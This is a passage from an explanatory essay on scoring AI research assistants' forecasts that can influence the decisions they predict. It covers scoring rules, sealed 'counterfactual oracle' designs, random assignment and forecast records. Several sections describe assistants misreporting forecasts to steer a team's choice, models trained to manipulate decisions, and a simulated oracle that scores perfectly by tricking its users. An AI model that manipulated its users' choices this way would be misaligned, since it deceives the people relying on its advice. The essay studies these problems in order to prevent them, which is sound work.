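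The team also can't fully rely on the forecasts for the directions it rejects, because neither assistant gains by correcting a forecast for C from 2% to 5% if the team will choose A anyway. This matters if the team later hires more people and wants to know which direction is second best.

Among symmetric rules, only relative scoring of this kind can overcome the impossibility result, so an ordinary training process is unlikely to provide the right incentive by accident. Developers could use two copies of the same model, but they would have to reward each copy for its own score. The two scores always sum to zero, so training on their total would teach the copies nothing.

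Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice of action. Without relative scoring, their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With relative scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

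In another test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training a model against a slightly different version of itself eliminated this behavior faster and more completely than just removing the reward for it. Hudson suggests that small disagreements helped because the more accurate version gained when the decision-maker chose the action the two versions disagreed about. Nobody has tried this with research assistants whose advice a team follows.

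Relative scoring could also make detailed conditions more practical. Hudson shows that a team can split its options in half, ask the assistants to compare the halves, keep the better one and repeat. For the 60 combinations of staffing, time and leader, this takes about six comparisons.

Instead of subtracting a rival's score, Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise in the outcome. If n similar projects get the same effort, the forecast is r and a share m of them succeeds, the score is

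(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

This score averages zero for an honest forecast, whether the real chance is 60% or 5%, so an easy direction has no advantage. The method needs at least two outcomes for each option, but two projects in the same new direction are rarely alike. It also doesn't reward honesty about the rejected direction, because an assistant that understated A's chance as 4% and gave C an honest 5% would still average zero.

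### A share in the result

The other solution drops the symmetry and rewards the assistant when the team succeeds. If the assistant gets one point for a success and none for a failure, it expects 0.60 points when the team chooses A and 0.05 when the team chooses C, so it has no reason to understate A's chance of success. But it also has no reason to report 60% instead of 90%, since the team would choose A either way.

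In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer also show how to get the forecaster's estimate of what the project is worth. The decision-maker sells the forecaster shares in the project, and each additional share costs more than the one before. The forecaster keeps buying until the next share costs more than its expected payout, so the decision-maker can infer the estimate from how many shares the forecaster buys.

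In a simple version, a forecast of r buys r shares. Each share pays 1 if the direction succeeds, and the total price is r²/2. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the assistant's score, where higher is now better, is

ry − r²/2 = ½[y − (r − y)²].

The squared gap is the Brier score, so this rule amounts to giving the assistant a point for success, subtracting its Brier score and halving the result.

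| Forecast for A | Forecast for C | Team chooses | Expected score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | A | 0.180 |
| 90% | 5% | A | 0.135 |
| 4% | 5% | C | 0.001 |

The assistant now does better by being honest about A than by exaggerating it or talking it down. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every rule that reliably produces honest recommendations has this basic form. They also prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the chosen project's results, its expected value, which for a yes-or-no result is the chance of success. Suppose one direction is certain to yield a result worth 1 point, and another has a 10% chance of a result worth 10. Both have an expected value of 1, so the rule can't reward the assistant for revealing which one is riskier. Any extra reward for getting this right would favor directions that are easy to predict.

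Boeken and colleagues found a partial way around this limit. If the team knows that its options differ in expected value by more than some minimum amount, it can add an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount without making a worse direction attractive. However, teams seldom know the minimum difference before they ask for forecasts, and if two directions are nearly equal, the bonus must be tiny.

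Rewarding assistants with shares also rules out betting on failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, with several forecasters, none may gain when the project does badly, so a team couldn't reward a skeptical assistant for correctly predicting that A will fail. The scores also depend on how good the team's options are. An assistant that honestly advises a team whose best direction has a 5% chance of success has an expected score of almost zero, while an equally good assistant has an expected score of 0.18 if its team has a direction with a 60% chance. A funder comparing the two assistants would need to account for the difference in their teams' options.

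Hudson objects that the decision-maker has to value each outcome, which is often difficult, and that outcomes can change what people value or how they report it. A team can wait and value only the result it gets. But research results are often ambiguous, and an assistant with a share in the project gains if the team judges them generously. Shares also give the assistant a stake in what happens, which people who want an AI that only answers questions hoped to avoid.

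An assistant might also have a stake in the choice from the start. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. If the forecaster predicts rain, the mayor will move a ceremony from the park to the hall. Similarly, a developer that sells computing power could prefer its assistant to recommend directions that need a lot of it. In the example with A and C, any outside benefit from C worth more than about 0.18 points would outweigh the reward for honesty.

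Boutilier shows how to cancel such an interest with an added payment, but the decision-maker must know how large the interest is. With only a rough idea of its size, the decision-maker can limit how far the forecaster will misreport but generally can't ensure honesty.

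## Random assignment and sealed forecasts as a clean test

A team can keep a forecast from influencing how much effort a research direction gets by sealing the forecast until the result is known. This tests whether an AI assistant can predict what would happen without its advice. The team can also choose some of its directions at random, so that the forecast doesn't decide which ones get a fair try. This tests whether the directions the assistant ranks highly do better than the others when both get the same effort.

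### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out a sealed design for a more alarming problem than research advice. They imagined an oracle clever enough to talk its readers into giving it more power, and looked for a way to make it useful without giving it any reason to try. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

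1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle answers before anyone knows whether people will read the answer.
3. A random draw seals the answer with some small probability, say one in ten.
4. If the draw seals it, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a proper score.
5. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

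The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is the proper scoring rule, and I is 1 for a sealed answer and 0 for any other. An answer that people read earns nothing, whatever it causes, so the oracle gains only by predicting what happens when nobody reads it. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that the answer stays sealed, and a sealed answer can't change that value. The response function is flat on exactly the occasions that count. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* makes the same argument with a diagram in which the real world, where people read the answer, has no effect on the oracle's reward.

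In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai restates the design as a way to train an ordinary machine learning model. The model keeps learning from new cases, which are chosen at random after it has answered them. Its answers don't influence the outcomes, and a simple automatic comparison produces the score. Dai quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on why the timing matters: if the model can't predict which cases will be chosen for training, it can't behave differently on them, so good behavior there carries over to the answers people read. Training on old data lacks this guarantee because new questions may differ from old ones.

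Dai also notes that the design does not rule out a trained model that pursues something other than its score on the current question, or one that answers badly while it adapts to a changed world. Commenters on the post debated whether training could produce a model that tries to improve its scores on later questions too. They worried more about evolutionary methods, which keep whichever versions do well over many questions, than about ordinary gradient training.

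### Accurate in private, wrong in public

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see the prediction, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people see the oracle's prediction of 6.

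The oracle, a small neural network, learned only from the sealed cases. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the public predictions. In the company example, the correct public forecast would have been the fixed point, 10.5, but the oracle had learned to predict 6.

Armstrong later compared four oracles in a simulation where each forecasts a number from −5 to 5 and the outcome depends on the forecast. On average, the outcome matches the forecast at −2 and at 4, but the outcome varies much more around 4. Armstrong also included a tiny range of forecasts near 2.5 where the oracle gets a perfect score by cheating, for example by tricking its users.

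| Oracle | Forecast it settles on | Average squared error when people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all past outcomes and ignores its own influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best-scoring one | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 finer values and keeps the best-scoring one | 2.5, the cheating region | 0 |
| Averages past outcomes from sealed turns only | 1 | 2 |

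The oracle that ignored its influence got worse as it learned, because each forecast shifted the next outcomes. Giving the score-seeking oracle more numbers to choose from improved its score but made it useless, because the finer grid happened to include the value that let it cheat. Armstrong and O'Rourke had proposed short lists of safe answers for this reason.

The sealed oracle used the same simple averaging as the first one. On one turn in ten, the simulation replaced the oracle's public forecast with zero, and the outcome then averaged 1, which the oracle soon learned to predict. When people see a forecast of 1, the outcome averages 2. (The error of 2 in the table follows from Armstrong's formulas.) The oracle's answer still has a clear meaning as a prediction of what would have happened if people had seen the default of zero instead. Armstrong drew the curve by hand to make these behaviors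 visible, so the simulation doesn't show how often any of them would occur with real assistants.

### Why sealed forecasts are hard to use in research

Results from sealed forecasts accumulate slowly. A team that asks for 50 forecasts a year, seals one in ten and waits two years for each result will have ten sealed results after four years. Sealing half of them would give it 50 results in the same time, but the team would have to make half its decisions without seeing the forecasts.

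Sealed forecasts can also leak. Anyone on the team can ask the same question again in another window, and Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly forbid asking a second oracle after the draw has sealed the first one's answer. An assistant that helps with the work could reveal its opinion without stating a probability, for example by suggesting ten follow-up experiments for one direction and two for another. The team would need to keep the forecasting assistant away from the project, or at least use a separate copy that never saw the forecast, though that copy might reach the same opinion by itself.

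Leaks between laboratories are harder to prevent. Consider two laboratories that use copies of one assistant and each seal one forecast in ten, with separate random draws. A direction has a 40% chance of success if nobody sees a forecast, and 0.3 + 0.5p if either laboratory sees a forecast of p. When the first laboratory seals its forecast, the second still reads its copy's forecast nine times in ten. The average success rate in the first laboratory's "sealed" cases is therefore

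0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5p) = 0.31 + 0.45p.

An assistant fitted to those cases would settle at about 56%, although the true figure without any forecast is 40%, because its copy's forecasts influenced the outcomes. If both laboratories used the same draw, they would seal their forecasts together and the assistant would learn 40%. Two partners could arrange this, but competing laboratories that use the same commercial assistant have no obvious way to do so.

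Even a perfectly sealed forecast predicts what will happen if the team never sees the advice, which may not be what the team wants to know. If nobody would work on direction B without encouragement, the correct sealed forecast for B is low, however promising B is. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests it even when the answer stays sealed. A research team can meet the same condition by committing three people to B for six months, then sealing a forecast of what they will achieve.

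A warning should forecast what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will defeat themselves. Take the earlier assistant that gave an experiment a 20% chance of success because its dataset was too small. If the team reads the warning and collects more data, the result doesn't count toward the assistant's score. If the random draw seals the warning, the team runs the original experiment, and the result is used to score the forecast. The same paper proposes a variant in which answers are sealed only in the oracle's model of the world, so people can read every real answer. No advice is withheld, but the answers then depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

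Sealing forecasts at random would also let researchers measure how reading a forecast affects a team's effort and success, which no study has yet measured in human teams. Among research directions with the same forecast, chance alone would decide which forecasts the team read. Any systematic difference in effort or success between the read and sealed groups would therefore be due to reading the forecast.

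### Choosing some directions by chance

Random choice can remove the incentive to misreport forecasts for directions that a team rejects. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a market that pays experts for improving the current forecasts. The market forecasts an 80% chance that developer B will finish on time and a 60% chance for developer A, so a manager is about to hire B. An expert who agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70% can get paid for correcting A's forecast only if the manager hires A, so the expert has to falsely push B's forecast below 70%.

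Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing each score by that chance, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If a team picks an option one time in ten, its score is multiplied by ten, so each forecast counts once on average, however likely the team was to pick that option.

In the previous section's example, direction A had a 60% chance of success, C had 5%, and the assistant gained by falsely giving A 4%. Now let the team pick the direction with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The assistant's expected Brier score for an honest report, with weights, is

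0.9 × (0.24 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.1) = 0.2875.

| Forecasts for A and C | Expected score without weights | Expected score with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 5% (honest) | 0.221 | 0.288 |
| 4% and 5% (talks A down) | 0.098 | 0.601 |

Lower scores are better, so the lie still helps the assistant if the team picks at random but forgets the weights. If the team applies the weights, the lie roughly doubles the assistant's expected score. The assistant doesn't need to know the selection probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters only have to trust that every probability is above zero.

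Random assignment sometimes has the team work on C, which lowers the team's chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. Picking C only once in a hundred decisions would reduce this loss to about half a percentage point, but then a single surprise success for C would add about 90 to the assistant's score. In a market that pays experts real money, the organizer's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest selection probability approaches zero.

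Committing to the random draw is also difficult. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who has just learned which developer is faster can't credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one. If an assistant expects the team to ignore an inconvenient draw, it again has a reason to mislead them.

The practical harm of a fixed rule is less clear. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simulated forecasters quickly learned to report accurately when the decision-maker chose partly at random. With a fixed rule, they learned to manipulate, but the decisions were still often surprisingly good.

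Teams can use the same weights to estimate how a whole list of directions would have done. For example, a funder gives each of its assistant's top 20 directions an 80% chance of funding and each of the other 80 a 5% chance. It funds 16 of the top 20, of which 12 succeed, and four of the other 80, of which one succeeds. The estimated number of successes if it had funded all 100 is 12 ÷ 0.8 + 1 ÷ 0.05 = 35. One more success among those four would raise the estimate to 55, so neither estimate is very reliable.

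### A real market with a random element

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used this method in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* to decide which published studies to repeat. In November 2021, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the 17 in between. Each of those 17 studies had a 2/17 chance of selection, so a correct share in either random pick paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens instead of one.

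Ten of the top 12 studies (83%) and four of the bottom 12 (33%) replicated, close to the market's predictions of 87% and 30%. The market's average Brier score over all 26 repeated studies was 0.188, better than the 0.249 that a constant forecast of the actual success rate would have scored. A survey of the same people before trading scored 0.202, so the market improved only slightly on asking them. Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap.

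The forecasts determined which studies were replicated but were unlikely to affect the results. The researchers had published an analysis plan for every study before anyone traded, and they used a fixed formula to set the sample sizes. They also tested the low-rated studies as thoroughly as the high-rated ones, which almost never happens under ordinary research funding. They didn't finish the replications and pay the traders until October 2023, even though repeating an online experiment is much quicker than most research.

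### How many projects it takes

The know-nothing assistant ranked equally good projects at random, and its ranking came true only because the funder followed it. Random funding would reveal this. The funder could randomly choose ten projects from the top of the list and ten from the rest, and give them equal budgets. Both groups would have a 50% success rate on average, so the assistant would no longer appear skilled.

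Projects with equal budgets can still get unequal effort from their teams and unequal treatment from the judges, so the funder should also hide the ranking from both groups until the results are in.

Ten projects in each group can easily give the wrong answer, though. With n projects in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

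| Projects in each group | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22 percentage points |
| 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 400 | 3.5 |

With ten projects in each group, a useless ranking would often appear to be 20 percentage points better or worse than chance. A real advantage of 10 points would be indistinguishable from this random variation. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require nearly 400 projects in each group.

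Larger differences can be detected with fewer projects, and the choice of comparison group affects the size of the difference. In the earlier example with 50 sound and 50 flawed directions, if an assistant could tell them apart, its top 20 would succeed 80% of the time. The other 80 include 30 sound directions, so they would succeed 42.5% of the time with the same funding. With ten projects from each group, the expected difference would be just under two standard errors. If the funder instead took its second group from the bottom of the list, where every direction is flawed, the expected difference would be 60 points, or more than three standard errors. That comparison would show that the assistant can tell the best directions from the worst, but not that it can rank the ones in between, where a funder is more likely to need help.

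Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a smaller version, in which a funder backs the oracle's top-ranked project and one random project from the same list. The funder then rewards the oracle based on how much better its pick does than the random one. One pair provides almost no evidence, but a funder that did this every year would build up a comparison group.

### Scoring forecasts against a pilot

A team doesn't have to deliberately fund weak options if it scores forecasts against something other than the final result. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose that the decision-maker use a private signal, such as early evidence about one option. Forecasters predict the signal and get paid for accuracy. The decision-maker then combines the signal with their forecasts and always picks the option that looks best. Because the signal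 determines their pay whichever option is chosen, forecasters gain nothing by influencing the choice.

For a research team, the signal could be a small pilot study whose result it keeps secret. If the assistants don't know which direction the pilot covers, they have a reason to be honest about all of them. Say the pilot comes out positive two-thirds of the time for a good direction and one-third of the time for a bad one, the rates in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation. An assistant that thinks a direction has an 80% chance of being good should forecast a positive pilot with probability

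0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%.

If the AI estimates that a direction has a 20% chance of success, it should forecast a 40% chance that the pilot succeeds. The team can convert the pilot forecast back into the direction's chance, but the pilot's noise weakens the incentive to forecast accurately. Overstating the direction's chance by 30 points raises the pilot forecast by only 10 points, so the expected penalty is a ninth of what it would be if the team scored a forecast of the direction itself.

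Wang and Pfeiffer also describe versions for a decision-maker who has no signal. One adviser can supply a signal in return for a share of the profits, or two advisers can supply signals and be paid partly for agreeing, with a correction that penalizes blind agreement. In a simulation of the basic version with two options and three forecasters, it took about five million rounds of learning for the decisions to become as good as those of a statistical model that saw every signal.

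The method assumes that the forecasters don't collude and that their signals are independent given the option's quality. AI assistants tend to make the same mistakes, so the version based on agreement looks doubtful for them. A real pilot avoids that problem, but it helps only if early results predict later ones well.

### Lotteries that funders already run

Several funders already choose some research projects by lottery. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, describe the usual method. Reviewers first set aside the applications that are clearly good enough or clearly not, and a lottery decides among the rest. Funders mostly do this for fairness, since reviewers can't reliably separate applications of similar quality. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* names programs in New Zealand, Germany, Switzerland and Austria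 that use some form of lottery.

The British Academy uses a lottery to award its Small Research Grants. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass. In the 2025–26 round, it awarded 244 grants of up to £10,000 from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If the usual share passed the threshold, each applicant in the draw had about a one-in-three chance. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026) confirms that the lottery continues.

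Winners and losers of these lotteries differ only by luck, so comparing them would measure the effect of funding. The Dutch grant study had to rely on applicants with near-identical scores instead. An assistant could also rate every application before the draw and seal its ratings. Comparing higher-rated winners with lower-rated ones would then measure its foresight, since all of them got funding. If 244 winners were split into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points for rates near 50%.

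Someone would still have to define success for a £10,000 humanities grant, and the test would not cover the applications that reviewers had already rejected. Many programs are also much smaller. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call that gets 100 applications and makes ten awards. A funder that split each year's ten awards into two groups of five would need 20 years to reach 100 awards in each group. They suggest that several funders run trials together, and warn that studying outcomes such as major scientific advances would require large samples and a long wait.

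### Where such tests are affordable

Automated experiments on small machine-learning problems are the easiest place to start. Bansal and colleagues gave each idea a 15-minute training run, so testing 100 high-ranked and 100 low-ranked ideas would take 50 hours of machine time. With runs this short, a team can test every idea, as they did, and doesn't need a lottery to choose among them.

In longer automated projects, occasionally choosing at random would still lower performance only slightly. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, letting a model choose the next program by reading plans and code improved the average score by only about 4% over random choice. If the loss is proportional, making one choice in ten at random would lower the score by about 0.4% and would keep producing evidence about whether the model's judgment was still worth following. This evidence would be especially useful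 late in a run, because Ji and Ding found that a judge without a record of past attempts became less reliable at that stage.

Some AI safety work also suits this test. The weak-to-strong experiment described earlier already had assigned directions and a clear score. It would have been a small version of the test if the researchers had also sealed a forecast for each direction beforehand and put equal effort into every direction.

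Long alignment agendas would be harder to test this way. Giving 200 of them three people for six months each would take 300 person-years, and there probably aren't 200 distinct agendas to compare. Many would need years to produce a result, and by then the assistant that ranked them would be obsolete. The results might also depend on each other, because a tool built for one agenda can save another from failing. And since few agendas end in a test with a clear score, the people judging the results would often be researchers who already had opinions about which agendas deserved to succeed.

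A team can still randomize smaller choices within an agenda, such as which of two experiments to run next, and seal the forecasts for those. It is unknown whether skill at choosing the next experiment carries over to choosing a five-year program. Jaffe and Sherburn saw efficiency drop when they hid the scoring method, which is a tentative reason for caution.

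## What a research forecast should record

A team that can't run a large randomized test can still keep notes that later show how a forecast might have influenced the outcome it predicted. Suppose an alignment project aims to detect when language models lie by reading their internal activity, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The team asks its AI assistant about this approach and fills in the first half of a record before work starts.

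### Before the work starts

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A detector will catch at least 80% of a model's lies and wrongly flag at most 5% of its honest answers |
| Test | 1,000 answers that an outside researcher keeps hidden until August 31 |
| How the team asked | Three times, listing the directions in a different order each time; the figures below are averages |
| Chance of passing | 5% if nobody on the team works on it, 30% with one person for six months, 65% with three (15 to 21 person-months) |
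| Expected staffing | If the leader reads the forecast, 20% chance of one person and 80% of three; otherwise 60% and 40% |
| Technical merit | 70% chance that the detector beats simply asking the model whether it lied, if both methods get equal tuning |
| Expected popularity | 80% chance that ten other groups publish work on such detectors within two years |
| Readers | The leader sees the chances of passing on March 1 and the expected staffing only after assigning people; the judge sees nothing until the verdict |

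Writing down the claim and the test stops the team from deciding afterward what it had been trying to show. Both should make sense without the project's other files. Before asking models to predict the results, Jaffe and Sherburn had to drop experiment descriptions that referred to earlier experiments.

A claim can be precise even if the experiment planned to test it can't settle it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that automated checks on AI-written hypotheses tend to test whether a hypothesis is specific, falsifiable and measurable, but not whether the planned comparison would settle it. For example, if an agent changes the method, the dataset and a training setting at once, a better score doesn't show that the method helped.

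Recording a separate chance of success for each staffing level keeps a correct forecast from looking wrong when staffing changes, but it doesn't account for who the researchers are or how motivated the forecast makes them.

The expected staffing figures are the assistant's estimate of its own influence. Combined with the chances of passing, they give an overall chance of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 65% = 58% if the leader reads the forecast and 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 65% = 44% otherwise. The assistant therefore estimates that its advice adds 14 percentage points. The team can check the staffing figures for forecasts the leader reads over many projects, because about 80% of directions with this entry should get three people. To check the other staffing figures, the team needs some forecasts that nobody read.

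The leader sees this entry last because they might take a statement that three people will probably work on the detector as a recommendation. Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant can estimate its own influence. There is some reason to doubt that it can, since Bansal and colleagues note that models' assessments of their own work are often unreliable.

Separate entries for merit and popularity show when an assistant is good at spotting fashions but poor at spotting methods that work, but they don't remove the advantage that a direction gets from earlier investment. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a study of news systems in a widely used language, which has data and early results ready, with one in a small language that has neither. A panel could reasonably call the first more feasible, but if readiness keeps deciding the competition,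 the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An assistant could likewise give a direction a high merit score because its data and tools already exist, so the forecast should also record which ones do.

The list of readers shows who could have reacted to the forecast, but not whether other laboratories got the same answer from the same assistant.

### After the result

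| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effort spent | 16 person-months |
| Reason for the choice | The advice: the leader had planned on one person before reading the forecast and assigned three afterward |
| Judge | The outside researcher, who did not know the forecast |
| Result | Failed: the detector caught 83% of lies but wrongly flagged 7% of honest answers. It did beat asking the model |
| Directions not pursued | Training models to admit lies: another group published a positive result. Comparing a model's answers to reworded questions: nobody tried it |

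Of the evidence of influence in the record, the leader's earlier plan is the easiest to collect. Comparing it with the later decision shows that the leader changed the plan after reading the advice. This evidence is imperfect, because the leader might have guessed what the assistant would recommend or added people anyway.

If the team had chosen the detector by lot, it would also need to record the odds, because the inverse-probability weights described earlier require them. After an ordinary decision, someone has to estimate the odds, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate is possible.

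Blind judging matters most when a result is close to the threshold, as this one is. A judge who knew about the 65% forecast might have decided that 7% was near enough to 5%, and the assistant's Brier score would have been 0.12 instead of 0.42. Hiding the forecast prevents it from swaying the judge, but the judge's own opinion of detectors could still affect the decision. Hiding it from the judge also has no effect on the people building the detector, who may have worked harder because they expected to succeed.

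The last entry distinguishes directions nobody tried from directions that failed. Another group succeeded with one direction the team rejected, which suggests the team may have chosen badly, though that group may have had more people. The record can only show that the result of the untried direction is unknown.

### What climate scientists gained by recording the conditions

Climate science provides the best evidence that it is useful to record what actually happened to a forecast's conditions. Climate projections assume a path for greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, called forcings. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were when the comparison used warming per unit of forcing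 instead.

This adjustment showed that five projections that had seemed wrong had modeled the climate well but assumed the wrong forcings. It also showed that one from 1970 had seemed right only because it overstated how strongly the climate responds and left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, and these two errors canceled out. A research team should check its successful forecasts in the same way. If the detector had passed with six people working on it, the 65% forecast, which assumed three, would deserve little credit.

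The comparison relied on warming being roughly proportional to forcing. No similar rule converts a team's chance of success with three people into its chance with two, so the team has to ask in advance for forecasts at several staffing levels.

### Central banks and their own interest rates

A central bank is more like a research team, because it controls one of the conditions in its forecasts. The Bank of England has usually forecast inflation by assuming that its interest rate will follow the path implied by financial markets. If forecast inflation is off target, readers can infer that the Bank will choose a different path, which would change the forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem at the best of times".

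The market path has also been a very poor guide to actual rates for the past 20 years. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) says that a bank unable to disclose its expected rate path should let its model produce one, rather than rely on an assumption that may be inappropriate. The lesson for a research team is to ask for forecasts at levels of effort it might actually choose, because a correct forecast for ten people could be useless to a team of six.

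Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke advised the Bank of England to single out large forecast errors that wrong assumptions about conditions such as energy prices and interest rates don't explain. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is its first attempt at a regular review of this kind. Staff put the actual paths of these and other conditions into the models behind the August 2021 forecast. According to Taylor, energy prices and other global factors explained much of the largest error, in late 2022. Staff could rerun the forecast because they still had the models, but a research team may not be able to question the same AI assistant again, since companies update and retire their models.

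### Short horizons and preregistration

Some Covid forecasters avoided the problem by looking ahead over periods so short that they expected new public health measures to make little difference (Bracher and colleagues, 2021, cited by Boeken and colleagues). A research team can do the same by forecasting next week's experiment after it has settled the staffing. This works only for short-term forecasts, so it doesn't help with the team's hardest choices, which are about the more distant future.

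Preregistration is the closest precedent for writing down the claim and the test. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if preregistration leaves less room to pick a flattering analysis. The comparison isn't conclusive, because researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

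Vaccaro also shows how much results can depend on which version of an experiment researchers choose. Across 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether irrelevant numbers sway language models' estimates, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro's proposed form therefore asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. A research forecast should record this too, because a team that keeps asking a model can probably get the answer it wants. Baig and colleagues found that even the order of the options can change a model's answer.

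*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before testing it. Neither this proposal nor Vaccaro's form has been tested in a trial yet.

### What researchers have tested with AI

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested one part of the record by having AI research agents fill in a prediction card before machine-learning experiments. Each card had six fields, including the direction and size of the expected change and a result that would prove the agent wrong. In one study, agents completed all six fields in 59 of 60 cases when asked, and in none of 60 ordinary proposals. With a free-text format, they wrote complete notes in only 20 of 144 cases, even when asked.

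The cards made the agents' commitments clear, but Ning and colleagues could not confirm that using the cards made forecasts more accurate. In the first study, the agents predicted improvement in 109 of the 111 cases where they stated a direction. They were right 58.6% of the time, and would have been right 57.7% of the time if they had always predicted improvement. The ranges that should have contained 80% of the outcomes contained 56%.

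The cards could also make forecasts look more reliable than they were. For experiments that predicted chemical toxicity, giving the forecasting model a card brought two forecasts of the same result about 65% closer together but hardly changed the average error. With a second model, the cards increased the error by about 11%. So if an assistant gives the detector nearly the same chance of success three times, that agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

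The models could use a good explanation when given one. In a separate test, Ning and colleagues wrote notes that disclosed the real mechanism behind a result, and the average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The agents' own explanations apparently contained much less useful information.

The rest of the record is a proposal, at least for AI research assistants. The chances at several levels of effort come from the theory of conditional forecasts. The staffing estimate, the split between merit and popularity, and the list of readers are inferences from the ways a forecast can influence research. Some grant-makers have used lotteries and followed up rejected applicants, but nobody seems to have used either method to check an AI assistant's advice. The closest precedent for blind judging is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who didn't tell the coding agent whether an idea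 was supposed to help.

### Readers who want one number

People tend to drop the conditions from conditional forecasts as they repeat them. In 2011 climate researchers developed four emissions scenarios, including a very high one called RCP8.5. Many people came to present it as "business as usual", though it was never a forecast. Skeptical Science, a climate science website, blames this partly on poor communication between the researchers who develop scenarios and those who use them. In 2026 scientists wrote that emissions that high had become implausible. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that President Trump took this as an admission that the United Nations' climate projections had been wrong.

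Experts can misread conditions too. *The best or worst is yet to come*, a study of 1,099 members of the public and 82 experts, found that people's beliefs about which emissions path was likely affected how they interpreted the same temperature ranges. BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a review of 25 central banks, says the public often treats interest-rate guidance as an unconditional commitment even when the bank ties it to specific developments.

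A single number has its own drawback. In an experiment with 1,600 people in the UK, *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) found that single-number inflation forecasts guided people's expectations slightly better at first than charts showing a range. But when the forecasts missed, people who had seen only the single number lost more confidence in them.

For research, a reasonable compromise is to change what the forecast reports once the staffing decision is made. Before the leader assigns people, the forecast should give a probability for each staffing level, so the leader can see how much extra people would help. Once three people are on the project, everyone else can have one number, 65%, with "three people for six months" written beside it.

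### Excuses, paperwork and withheld advice

If a forecast's conditions are vague, a team can use them to excuse any miss. The detector team spent 16 person-months instead of 18, but its record gave a range that included 16, so it couldn't say that the 65% forecast never applied. It could still say that its people were too inexperienced. If it discounts a miss for a reason like that, it should also discount any success to which the same reason applies.

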